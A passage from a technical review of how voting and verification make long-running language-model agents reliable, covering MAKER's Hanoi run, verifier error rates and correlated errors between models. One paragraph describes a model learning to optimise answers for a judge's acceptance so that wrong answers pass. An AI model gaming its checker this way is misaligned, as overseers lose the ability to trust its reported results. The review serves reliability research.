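A single successful run is weak evidence about how often MAKER would succeed. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The record of steps within the run is more convincing, because the number of undecided steps fell as predicted and the researchers could examine the steps that came close to failing.

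No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the 20-disk run. *LEAD* (2026) supports one of the run's premises. It reports that OpenAI's o4-mini had uniformly low error rates on Hanoi steps, at most 8% with up to 12 disks. An error rate of 8% at every step would still allow a million-step run if each winning answer needed a lead of 7 votes. *LEAD* also reports that the model usually gets some steps of another puzzle wrong, and that voting failed there.

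The most obvious objection is that a short program can solve this puzzle without a million model calls. Brooker (2025), in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, made this point about the Apple study three months before MAKER appeared. He had asked Kiro, an AI coding tool, to build a Towers of Hanoi game, and argued that the important question is what systems built with language models can do. Meyerson and colleagues excluded such tools because they wanted to study the model's own reasoning. They also separated insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and put the strategy in the prompt so that any failure would be one of execution.

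That is a fair defence of the puzzle as a test of error correction. It does not justify Cognizant's broader claim of a "multi-agent advantage", comparable to quantum advantage, in which many agents achieve what no single-agent model can. All the agents were calls to the same model, and one model that can run code could produce the full list of moves. Voting on model calls makes more sense for steps that no one can easily program, but on those steps it is also harder to match answers and to know the right one in advance.

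Step 10,241 also helps answer the objection that real tasks can tolerate occasional mistakes. The researchers reply that requiring perfection exposes every kind of error, and a benchmark that allowed one wrong move in a thousand would have given them no reason to examine that step. But where an agent can notice and undo its mistakes later, voting on every step may be more protection than the task needs.

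The researchers also made a first attempt, using multiplication problems, to automate the planning they had supplied for Hanoi. Some calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results. Other calls voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a set depth. Further calls then solved the smallest problems and combined the answers, again with voting. Accuracy rose with the number of votes required to win, until the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. It did better than a single agent on both sizes.

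This trial is closer to ordinary work because models both proposed and chose the plan. But multiplication has well-known methods and one correct result, and the problems were far shorter than a million steps. Meyerson and colleagues list problems that a general version would still have to handle, including an unknown number of steps, steps of unequal difficulty, and plans that agree in substance but are worded differently.

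## Verification and the error rate of the checker

Voting works only if the right answer to a step is also the most common one. Verification doesn't require this, because it tests each answer separately. A verifier is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. It accepts a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *f*, so its false rejection rate is 1 − *a* and its false acceptance rate is *f*. Both rates are zero for a perfect verifier, but real verifiers make both kinds of error.

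Unlike a vote, which compares answers with each other, a check compares an answer with a standard. At step 10,241 of the MAKER run, every sample that proposed an illegal move counted as a vote for that move, but a check against the puzzle's rules would have rejected it however many samples agreed. Legality is a weaker standard than correctness, though, because a legal move can lead away from the solution.

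### The odds rule

Suppose that a model's answer is right with probability *p*, and that the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right. An answer is then right and accepted with probability *pa*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*f*

An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds of correctness by *a*/*f*. If several verifiers err independently and all accept, their ratios multiply.

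For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 855 of the 900 right ones and 10 of the 100 wrong ones. The odds that an answer is right rise from 9:1 among all answers to 85.5:1 among accepted ones, a factor of 9.5.

| Acceptances | Odds that the answer is right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
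| 0 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 85.5 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 812 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 73,000 | 0.0014% |
| 7 | 63 million | 1.6 in 100 million |

For a million-step task to have a 95% chance of success, the error rate per step can be at most about 5 in 100 million. Requiring six acceptances per step leaves an error rate of about 15 in 100 million, so each step needs seven.

In first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting between two answers, each vote in the lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is right by *p*/(1 − *p*). For a model that is right 90% of the time, this factor is 9, close to the 9.5 from one of these checks. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the voting factor drops to 1.5, but the check's factor stays at 9.5 as long as the verifier's two rates don't change.

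### A threshold at zero information

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives a threshold theorem from this rule. If *a*/*f* is above 1, enough independent checks can make the error rate as small as desired, and the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the reliability required. If the ratio is 1, an acceptance carries no information. If it is below 1, the designer can reverse the verdicts, as von Neumann did with gates that are usually wrong.

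Moore and Shannon's relay networks have the same threshold. Requiring several acceptances in a row corresponds to connecting relays in series. The software that combines the verdicts has to be free of errors, just as the wiring between the relays does.

In Aksu's main example, a model is right 55% of the time and each verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Five acceptances reduce the error rate from 45% to 0.08%. Aksu puts the total at a few dozen calls, including those for answers that have to be replaced, compared with about 1,400 for voting. The 1,400 figure comes from a general upper bound for votes of fixed size. First-to-ahead-by-*k* voting with a lead of 35 would get the error rate below 0.1% in about 350 votes on average, so checking takes about a tenth as many calls in this example.

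The theorem also covers tasks that split recursively into subtasks. Suppose every task splits into three, and the model solves the smallest subtasks 55% of the time and combines three correct results successfully 90% of the time. It then completes the whole task 15% of the time with one level of division and 0.3% with two. With seven checks on each of the smallest subtasks and each combination, a tree with four levels of division and 121 nodes would succeed at least 99% of the time. Aksu concludes that such division works at any depth only if an informative verifier exists, but by Aksu's own theorem, voting would also work at every node where the model is right more than half the time.

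### What checks cost

Zhao and colleagues use a path with *n* forks to prove their lower bound on the number of calls an agent needs without checks. At each fork, the model is slightly more likely to pick the correct branch than a wrong one. A wrong branch leads to forks that look just like those on the correct path, so nothing later reveals the mistake. The longer the path, the more certain the agent has to be at each fork before it moves on. This is a worst case. In much real work, a mistake shows up later, for example when a program won't run.

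If a perfect verifier checks every step, the agent repeats each step until the verifier accepts the answer. This takes an average of 1/*p* answers and 1/*p* checks per step, where *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right. If the model is right 60% of the time, that is about 1.7 answers and 1.7 checks per step, regardless of the task's length. Without checks, a path with a million forks takes at least 92 calls per step.

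For imperfect checks, Zhao and colleagues give the exact error and cost. If *t* independent checks must all accept, one attempt produces an accepted answer with probability

*s* = *paᵗ* + (1 − *p*)*fᵗ*

The agent therefore needs 1/*s* answers per step on average, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

*q* = (1 − *p*)*fᵗ*/*s*

A run of *n* steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table applies these formulas to a million steps, a 95% chance of success, and verifiers that accept 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The agent stops checking an answer once a verifier rejects it.

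| Probability that an answer is right | Acceptances needed | Answers per step | Checks per step | Votes per step without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 2.5 | 11.3 | 210 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 15.9 | 27.6 | impossible if the wrong answers agree |

If checking an answer takes as much work as producing one, voting takes less work overall than checking when the model is almost always right, and the two methods take about the same work when it is right 90% of the time. Checking takes far less work when the model is right only 60% of the time, and it still works when the model is usually wrong. A single verifier that accepts 95% of right answers could replace all seven checks used for the 90% model only if it accepted at most about 4 in 10 million wrong answers.

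False rejections increase the number of calls. About 30% of right answers fail at least one of seven checks, and the agent has to produce a new answer each time. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of answers per step grows as a power of the task's length. A task a thousand times as long needs roughly 17% more answers per step with these verifiers, and about three times as many with verifiers like those in Aksu's example. The logarithm in *Odds Law* therefore describes the number of acceptances needed, not the total number of calls. Aksu acknowledges the extra factor and considers it small when verifiers rarely reject right answers.

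A designer can avoid much of this waste by weighing the verifiers' verdicts instead of requiring unanimity. In the 90% example, a rejection divides the odds that an answer is right by 18, because verifiers reject 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Eight acceptances and one rejection are still enough for a million steps.

The agent also needs a rule for answers that keep failing. If it requires seven acceptances but keeps the tenth answer when all ten have failed, the error rate rises to about 13 in a million per step, more than 250 times the limit. If it stops and asks for help instead, it will do so about 50 times in a million steps. Aksu applies a standard decision rule, under which the agent accepts an answer only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 minus the loss from stopping divided by the loss from an error. If an error is 100 times as bad as a stop, the agent should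 accept only answers that are more than 99% likely to be right.

### Mistakes that every verifier misses

Seven checks are enough only if the verifiers miss different mistakes. Suppose instead that 1% of wrong answers pass every verifier, and that each verifier independently accepts 9.1% of the rest. Each verifier still accepts 10% of wrong answers overall.

| Acceptances | Error rate, independent mistakes | Error rate, 1% shared |
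|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| 4 | 0.0014% | 0.137% |
| 7 | 1.6 in 100 million | 0.16% |
| 50 | practically 0 | 1.4% |

When the verifiers share mistakes, the error rate never falls below 0.137%. It rises again after the fourth check, because further checks keep rejecting right answers but never catch the wrong answers that all the verifiers miss. Even if the verifiers accepted every right answer, the error rate would not fall below 0.11%. At 0.137%, the agent accepts a wrong answer about once in 730 steps, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds 25% of the time.

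To detect the problem, a designer has to give several verifiers the same wrong answers and count how often all of them accept. Testing each verifier separately would not reveal it, because each verifier's two acceptance rates are the same in both cases.

Mistakes can also repeat when one model checks an answer several times. When GPT-6 Astra checked arithmetic steps for Zhao and colleagues, it accepted its own mistakes at a different rate from errors the researchers had planted. Planted errors may therefore give a misleading estimate of how many real mistakes a verifier accepts. Zhao and colleagues extend their formula by giving each wrong answer its own probability of acceptance and averaging the *t*-th powers of these probabilities. As *t* grows, the answers that the verifier accepts most readily come to dominate the average.

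Aksu proves that verifiers examining the same evidence can't decide more reliably than the best possible judgment of that evidence. If ten model calls read the same program, no way of combining their verdicts can recover information that the text doesn't contain, but running the program adds new evidence. For a large vote between two answers, the error floor is the probability of a case in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

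### Verifiers that are either right or silent

The theory in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* assumes that verifiers never accept a false claim. A task consists of many small claims, such as "this step of the proof is valid", and each verifier tests a group of them. Agents and verifiers may give no verdict, and messages may get lost, but every verdict that arrives is right. Coding theorists make the same assumption about channels that erase bits but never flip them. The paper adapts their method, density evolution, to calculate how the share of unresolved claims changes with each round of messages.

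One of its examples is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic slip in step 3. Agents confirm steps 1 and 2 but give no verdict on steps 3 and 4. One verifier accepts steps 1 and 4 as a group, which confirms step 4. Another rejects steps 1 to 3 as a group. Steps 1 and 2 are valid, so the error must be in step 3.

A pass is more informative than a failure because it confirms every claim in the group. A failure identifies the faulty claim only if the agents already know that all the others are valid. Suppose each group contains six claims, 90% of claims are valid, and the agents have already confirmed 80% of the valid ones. One test then confirms a given valid claim 59% of the time but identifies a given invalid claim only 19% of the time.

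The paper finds a sharp threshold for parity checks, the kind used in error-correcting codes. If each claim belongs to three groups of six and no verifier or message fails, repeated rounds resolve practically all claims when the agents initially leave fewer than about 42.9% open. If they leave 45% open, then by the same equations about 32% stay open permanently. Pass-or-fail tests have no such sharp threshold. Two faulty claims in one group can mask each other, so some claims generally stay open even if every verifier works.

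In the model, losing messages can also do more damage than silencing the same share of verifiers. In a calculation with parity checks and 40% of claims initially unresolved, losing 10% of messages left 33% of claims unresolved, whereas silencing 10% of verifiers left 15%. To settle one claim in a group of six, a verifier must receive five messages and send one, and losing any of these six messages prevents the result.

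The paper states that its theory doesn't cover confidently wrong messages or failures with a common cause, such as shared training data. It also defines a correct claim as one that meets the system's own standard, so code that passes an incomplete test suite counts as correct. The theory is therefore useful for finding where an agent system will get stuck, but not for estimating how often it will finish with a wrong result.

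### Proof assistants, tests and model judges

Proof assistants come closest to giving either a correct answer or none. Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from fixed rules. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* reports that Hilbert, a system that combines language models with Lean, solved 99.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised mathematics problems. That figure measures how often Hilbert found a proof, not how often Lean errs. A bug in the kernel could make Lean accept an invalid proof. Lean may also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement if a person or model translated the original problem into Lean incorrectly.

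Compilers and test suites apply weaker standards. A compiler can reject a program that uses text where a number is required, but it accepts many programs that calculate the wrong result. Tests check what a program does, but only for the inputs they contain. CodeR, a system in which some agents write code and others run tests, solved 28.33% of SWE-bench-lite, a benchmark of real software problems. CodeR's tasks are too different from Hilbert's for their scores to show which verifier is better.

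Adding tests helps only if they can catch errors that the existing tests miss. A thousand tests that never use an empty file will all miss a bug that appears only with empty files. When applying the odds rule, we therefore can't treat their false acceptances as independent, and the thousandth test may add almost no evidence of correctness.

Models can judge kinds of work that no program can test, but a model can agree with a reference at a high rate and still accept many wrong answers. In *KCSAT-ML*, GPT-5 accepted 351 answers that the matching program rejected, which was only 0.5% of all answers. If 90% of the answers had been right and the program had made no mistakes, GPT-5 would have accepted 5% of the wrong answers. GPT-5 was also given the reference answer, which an agent's verifier usually doesn't have.

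Model judges can also use a lot of compute. In Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic task, a check by GPT-6 Astra used almost as many tokens as an answer, so another vote would have used only slightly more than a check. With voting over 15 samples per step, the model got all 96 steps across six chains right, although a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% per step.

A verifier's false-acceptance rate can also rise after someone has measured it. Aksu considers a model that optimises its answers for acceptance, which it may learn to do if its training rewards passing the check. The relevant rate is then the highest one the model can achieve with wrong answers, not the average over ordinary mistakes. A sound proof checker is safe from this because its rules don't depend on how the model found the proof, but learned judges often lack this protection. If a model can find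 wrong answers that a judge accepts as readily as right ones, the ratio *a*/*f* falls to 1 and further checks by that judge add no reliability.

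## Independence of errors between copies and between models

Voting and repeated checking both work by multiplying small probabilities, which is valid only if errors are independent. Two copies err independently if

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong)

If two copies make errors independently and each is wrong on 1% of questions, both should be wrong on about one question in 10,000, the product of their error rates. With more copies, the same product rule has to hold for every group of them.

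### Independent samples, correlated errors

Repeated calls to one model seem to satisfy this rule, because the software makes new random choices each time. For any single question, they do satisfy it. If the model gets question *x* wrong with probability *e*(*x*), two samples are both wrong with probability *e*(*x*)². But a task contains many questions, and *e*(*x*) differs between them. Over the whole task, the probability of a double error is the average of *e*(*x*)², which equals

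P(both wrong) = *e*² + Var(*e*(*x*))

Here *e* is the average error rate, and the variance measures how much the error rate varies from question to question. Since a variance is never negative, resampling a model produces at least as many double errors as there would be if the errors were independent.

The table shows four ways to reach an average error rate of 1%. It assumes that all wrong answers to a question agree.

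| Where the errors fall | Two samples both wrong | Vote of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, 1% of the time | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| A tenth of questions, 10% of the time | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| One question in 50, half the time | 0.5% | 1% |
| One question in 100, every time | 1% | 1% |

An ordinary benchmark, which asks each question once, would give all four models the same score. MAKER's voting formula is correct for each step if *p* is the probability of a right answer at that step, but using the average *p* for a whole task can greatly overstate reliability.

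### Common causes in machines

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several copies fail for one shared reason. For example, an aircraft crashed in the 1980s because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures hits all the copies at once and that the rest are independent. A vote among three copies then fails with probability of about

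3((1 − β)*e*)² + β*e*

If *e* is 1% and β is 10%, the result is 0.12%, four times the 0.03% that independence predicts. Adding copies shrinks only the first term, so the error rate cannot fall below β*e*, here 0.1%, and redundancy can reduce it by a factor of at most 1/β. The error bursts in Google's quantum memory also set a lower limit on its error rate.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

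Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so running three copies gives no protection against them. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the results. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that the success of redundant hardware does not show that this works, because hardware parts often wear out independently, while design faults need not cause independent failures.

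*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

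Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on 0.9% of inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, the chance of this happening even once in the million tests would be less than one in a trillion.

A NASA-led group later collected similar data from 20 programs written at four universities. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) gives both sets of failure rates. The last column is the highest rate that independent failures could produce at the same average reliability.

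| Experiment | One version | Vote of three | Vote of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.07% | 0.004% | 0.00015% |
| NASA | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.011% |

In the first experiment, voting made failures about 17 times rarer, but it would have made them more than 400 times rarer if errors had been independent. The gap was much smaller in the second experiment, although the researchers again rejected independence.

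David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already published an explanation in 1985. They defined the difficulty of an input as the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. The teams work independently, so their programs fail independently on any given input. But some inputs are difficult for everyone, so the variance formula for repeated samples also applies to programs. Difficulty doesn't have to vary extremely to produce the 0.004% in the table, which would result if all failures fell on 3.6% of the inputs and each program still handled 98% of those correctly. The questionnaires support this explanation, because the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

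Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students defended N-version programming, arguing that the student programmers had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Their own study of six versions in six languages found 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. They also argued that a voter gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar, since different wrong outputs cannot form a majority.

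Knight and Leveson replied that voting depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, not on whether their faults are identical. In their own programs, faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code had caused failures on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested for independence, and the NASA programs, developed by a closely related process, failed a test of independence. The reply is convincing on independence, but a 17-fold reduction in failures is still useful. The point about different wrong outputs also applies to votes among language models.

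Designers can also use diverse programs to detect errors instead of outvoting them. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed, leaving the crew to rely on backup procedures. This protects against any error that only one program makes, but not against an error that both make in the same way.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have revived interest in the method by making extra versions easy to write. The extra versions are useful only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

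### How strongly models' errors are correlated

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured this for 28 models. The models had to approve or reject 1,557 items in four tasks:

- 400 factual claims, each with a piece of evidence
- 400 worked mathematics solutions, half of them with a planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 of them altered so that they failed a test
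- 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions

Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7, with a one-word verdict and no written reasoning. This produced 174,384 votes.

To describe how the votes depend on each other, Li and Hai use a model from credit risk. Each voter has a hidden score for an item,

*Z* = √ρ *W* + √(1 − ρ) ε

where all voters share *W* and each has its own ε. Both are random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Let Φ(*z*) be the probability that such a number is at most *z*. A voter with accuracy *p* is right when its score is at most Φ⁻¹(*p*). The latent correlation ρ is 0 if voters share nothing and 1 if they always err together.

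The latent correlation ρ is higher than the ordinary correlation between errors. If two voters are each wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.6, they are both wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The ordinary correlation between their errors is about 0.37.

For repeated samples from the same model, the median latent correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. A vote among three such samples reduced the combined rate of false approvals and rejections by only about 0.001. For open models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6, with most pairs between 0.24 and 0.85.

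These estimates are rough. About 18% of the pairwise calculations hit a mathematical limit, and the method cannot handle models that approve or reject almost everything. The estimates are still useful for prediction. Li and Hai fitted the correlations on half the items and predicted how well committees would do on the other half. The predictions explained 97% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% when Li and Hai assumed independence.

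### The error floor

The same model gives the error rate that remains however many copies vote. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Fix the shared number *W* at a value *w*. The voters are now independent, and each is right with probability *q*(*w*) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ *w*)/√(1 − ρ)).
2. With very many voters, the share of right votes is almost exactly *q*(*w*). The majority is therefore wrong if *q*(*w*) is below ½.
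3. This happens when the expression inside Φ is negative, which means that *w* is greater than Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ.
4. *W* has a standard normal distribution, so the probability of this is

error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

If *p* is 0.8, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 0.842. Dividing by √0.6, or 0.775, gives 1.09, and Φ(−1.09) is about 0.14. Even an unlimited number of voters would reduce the error rate only from 20% to about 14%.

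| Accuracy of one voter | Floor at ρ = 0.3 | Floor at ρ = 0.6 | Floor at ρ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.2% | 14% | 18% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 0.13% | 0.58% |
| 99.9% | 0.0000008% | 0.003% | 0.04% |

Over a million steps with 99.9% accuracy, the expected number of failed votes is about 0.01 at a correlation of 0.3, but 33 at 0.6 and 400 at 0.85. The correlation would have to be below about 0.34 for a 95% chance that no vote fails.

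The million-step figures only illustrate how sensitive the result is. They depend on the far tail of a normal distribution, whereas Li and Hai measured models on tasks where errors were common. If every copy failed together on one step in 10,000, a million steps would contain 100 failures, even if errors on the other steps were independent.

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the floor on the error rate. Li and Hai prove that if errors are correlated on both good and bad items, any rule that uses only the votes keeps a positive error rate. When errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an item is good than approval by eight voters out of nine, because unanimity can indicate that all the voters made the same mistake.

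### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Approve-or-reject tasks have only one wrong answer, so wrong votes always agree. Multiple-choice tests also show whether models that are wrong choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

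Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They subtract the agreement expected by chance, given each model's accuracy, and divide by the largest possible excess:

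κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The similarity measure κ is based on the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar. Among 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. κ was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not account for the trend.

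Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of both results. If a key is wrong, good models agree on the right answer and are all marked wrong. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so their figures don't show how often models err on the same question, which also affects the outcome of a vote. The measure κ reflects both how often models err together and whether they choose the same wrong answer, but combines the two in a single number.

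*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in the study got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such questions would be only about 0.02, even if every model were wrong 70% of the time.

Similarity between models also affects verification. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without seeing the solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Using a different model as the verifier therefore doesn't guarantee that it will catch the mistakes.

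### The Six Sigma Agent's assumption

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) treats different random seeds as enough to make errors independent. A seed is the number from which software generates its random choices. The system, built by the company Lyzr, divides a task into small actions, samples each action five times, groups similar answers and takes a vote. If the vote is unclear, it takes up to 13 samples. The paper reports that this reduces the error rate from 5% of actions to 3.4 per million, the Six Sigma target in manufacturing.

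Different seeds make samples independent for one fixed question, but they don't make all questions equally difficult. The paper does consider correlated errors, using a formula much like the beta-factor model:

error of the vote = (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ*e*

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between repeated samples, 0.18 when the temperature varies, and 0.08 between models from different families. With an error rate of 5%, even a correlation of 0.08 gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the reported rate.

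The paper nevertheless concludes that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, because it solves the formula for 1 − ρ instead of ρ. Under the correct solution, 13 agents could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005. Eleven agents would miss the target even if their errors were independent.

The formula describes only one pattern of correlation, so 4,000 is not a firm prediction. In Li and Hai's model, an ordinary correlation of 0.08 at this error rate corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.26, near the low end of what they measured between model families. The floor would then be about 600 errors per million, which is still far above the target.

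A system that takes more samples only after an unclear vote will accept a wrong answer if at least four of the first five samples agree on it. If all wrong samples give the same answer, this happens about 30 times per million, even when errors are independent.

Confirming an error rate of 3.4 per million with 95% confidence would require about 880,000 checked actions with no errors. The paper acknowledges that voting cannot correct errors that all agents share, and reports that voting failed on ambiguous tasks and on tasks that required specialist knowledge no agent had.

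### Which remedies reduce the correlation

Using different models helps, but less than the number of models suggests. The latent correlation averages 0.84 for one model. Lowering it to 0.6 reduces the error floor from 18% to 14% for voters that are right 80% of the time, and would reduce it by a factor of about eleven for voters that are right 99.9% of the time.

Li and Hai also compared committees of three models with committees of 25. The larger committees had 21% lower losses in fact-checking, 13% in code review and 11% on the questions about misconceptions, but 3% higher losses in mathematics. After controlling for capability and task, they found no clear advantage in choosing models from different families rather than the same one.

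Adding weaker models can also make the vote worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. A majority vote among 15 independent models, each right 75% of the time, would be right 98% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a system can use a right answer only if it can recognise it, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

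Evidence that changing the prompt or the temperature makes errors more independent is mixed. Meyerson and colleagues suggested rewording MAKER's prompt between samples but did not measure the effect. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and others in which a model's outputs stayed similar despite different prompts or sampling settings. The drop from 0.42 to 0.18 reported by Patel and colleagues is more encouraging, but it comes from the company's own business tasks.

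In a fact-checking test with five models, letting the models reason before they voted reduced the latent correlation between samples of the same model from 1.00 to 0.80 (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.98). Correlations between models also fell among eleven open models, most clearly in fact-checking and on the misconception questions. Li and Hai found no clear change among eight leading commercial models, though they had few usable pairs.

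A different method can in principle do better than another sample. For methods A and B,

P(both wrong) = *e*(A) × *e*(B) + Cov(*e*(A, *x*), *e*(B, *x*))

The covariance is positive if the same questions are difficult for both methods. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. For example, reading a program and running it may miss different kinds of mistakes. But different methods can also miss the same ones. Knight and Leveson describe a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suspect that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

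### Why the puzzle steps did better

MAKER drew all its samples from one model, yet its votes succeeded on more than a million steps. The double errors in that run show that its samples were not fully independent either, but its task differed from Li and Hai's in several ways that probably helped the voting succeed.

MAKER's prompt contained everything relevant to the move, so the model needed no outside knowledge. Most errors were occasional slips that a new sample could avoid. The puzzle's error rates were also low and fairly even across steps, which keeps their variance small. When a task does require outside knowledge, a model that has learned a common misconception will probably repeat it in every sample, and other models may have learned it from similar text.

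Its answers also had many parts, so wrong votes could split between different positions. Li and Hai's models had to give a one-word verdict, which left little room for samples to differ. No experiment has measured how much each of these effects contributed.

Counting double errors, as Meyerson and colleagues did before their run, can reveal strong correlation on a new task, but it can't establish the reliability a million-step run needs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence between program versions when required failure rates are extremely low. The same limit applies to agents. To show with 95% confidence that votes fail on no more than 5 steps in 100 million, a designer would have to test about 60 million steps with known answers and find no failed votes.

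## Steps on which the model is usually wrong

Correlated errors are most harmful on steps that a model usually gets wrong, because each extra sample is more likely to add a wrong vote than a right one. The threshold theorems assume there are no such steps, but a low average error rate doesn't guarantee this. A step is hard for a model if the model gets it wrong more often than right, or gives one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one.

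### Voting below one half

When a step has one right and one wrong answer, the odds that first-to-ahead-by-*k* voting picks the right one are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ, where *p* is the probability that a sample is right. If *p* is below ½, *p*/(1 − *p*) is below 1, so a larger *k* makes the right answer less likely to win. The table gives the right answer's chance of winning.

| Required lead *k* | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.3 |
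|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 77% | 50% | 23% | 7% |
| 5 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 1.7% | 0.02% |

If a model is right 99.9% of the time on 254 steps of a run and 40% of the time on one other step, its average error rate over the 255 steps is 0.33%. With that average, MAKER's formula gives a success rate of 99.999% for runs that require a three-vote lead at each step. The actual success rate would be 23%, lower than the 31% from taking one sample per step.

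*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when there are more than two possible answers, the most likely answer almost always wins once there are enough votes, even if it is wrong. Aksu shows that correlation between voters only slows a majority vote's convergence on the right answer, provided it never pushes the voters' chance of being right below one half.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers the chance of a right answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. Voting over 64 samples lowered it on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because large gains on some questions outweighed the losses on most. In a chain of steps, however, success on one step cannot make up for failure on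 another. Both models are small and the questions are very hard for them, so the percentages are weak evidence about stronger models.

Bahuguna found no reliable way to warn an agent that a step is hard. On the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, the vote was right only 29% of the time, less often than on the questions where they agreed least. Qwen's confidence in its chosen letter didn't help either, because it was about the same for right and wrong samples on the same question.

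A verifier can correct a hard step only if at least one sample is right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) took 16 samples per question from three models on 150 questions. The majority was right in 78% of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the samples 43% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would have found no right answer in more than half of the failures.

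### Checkers Jumping

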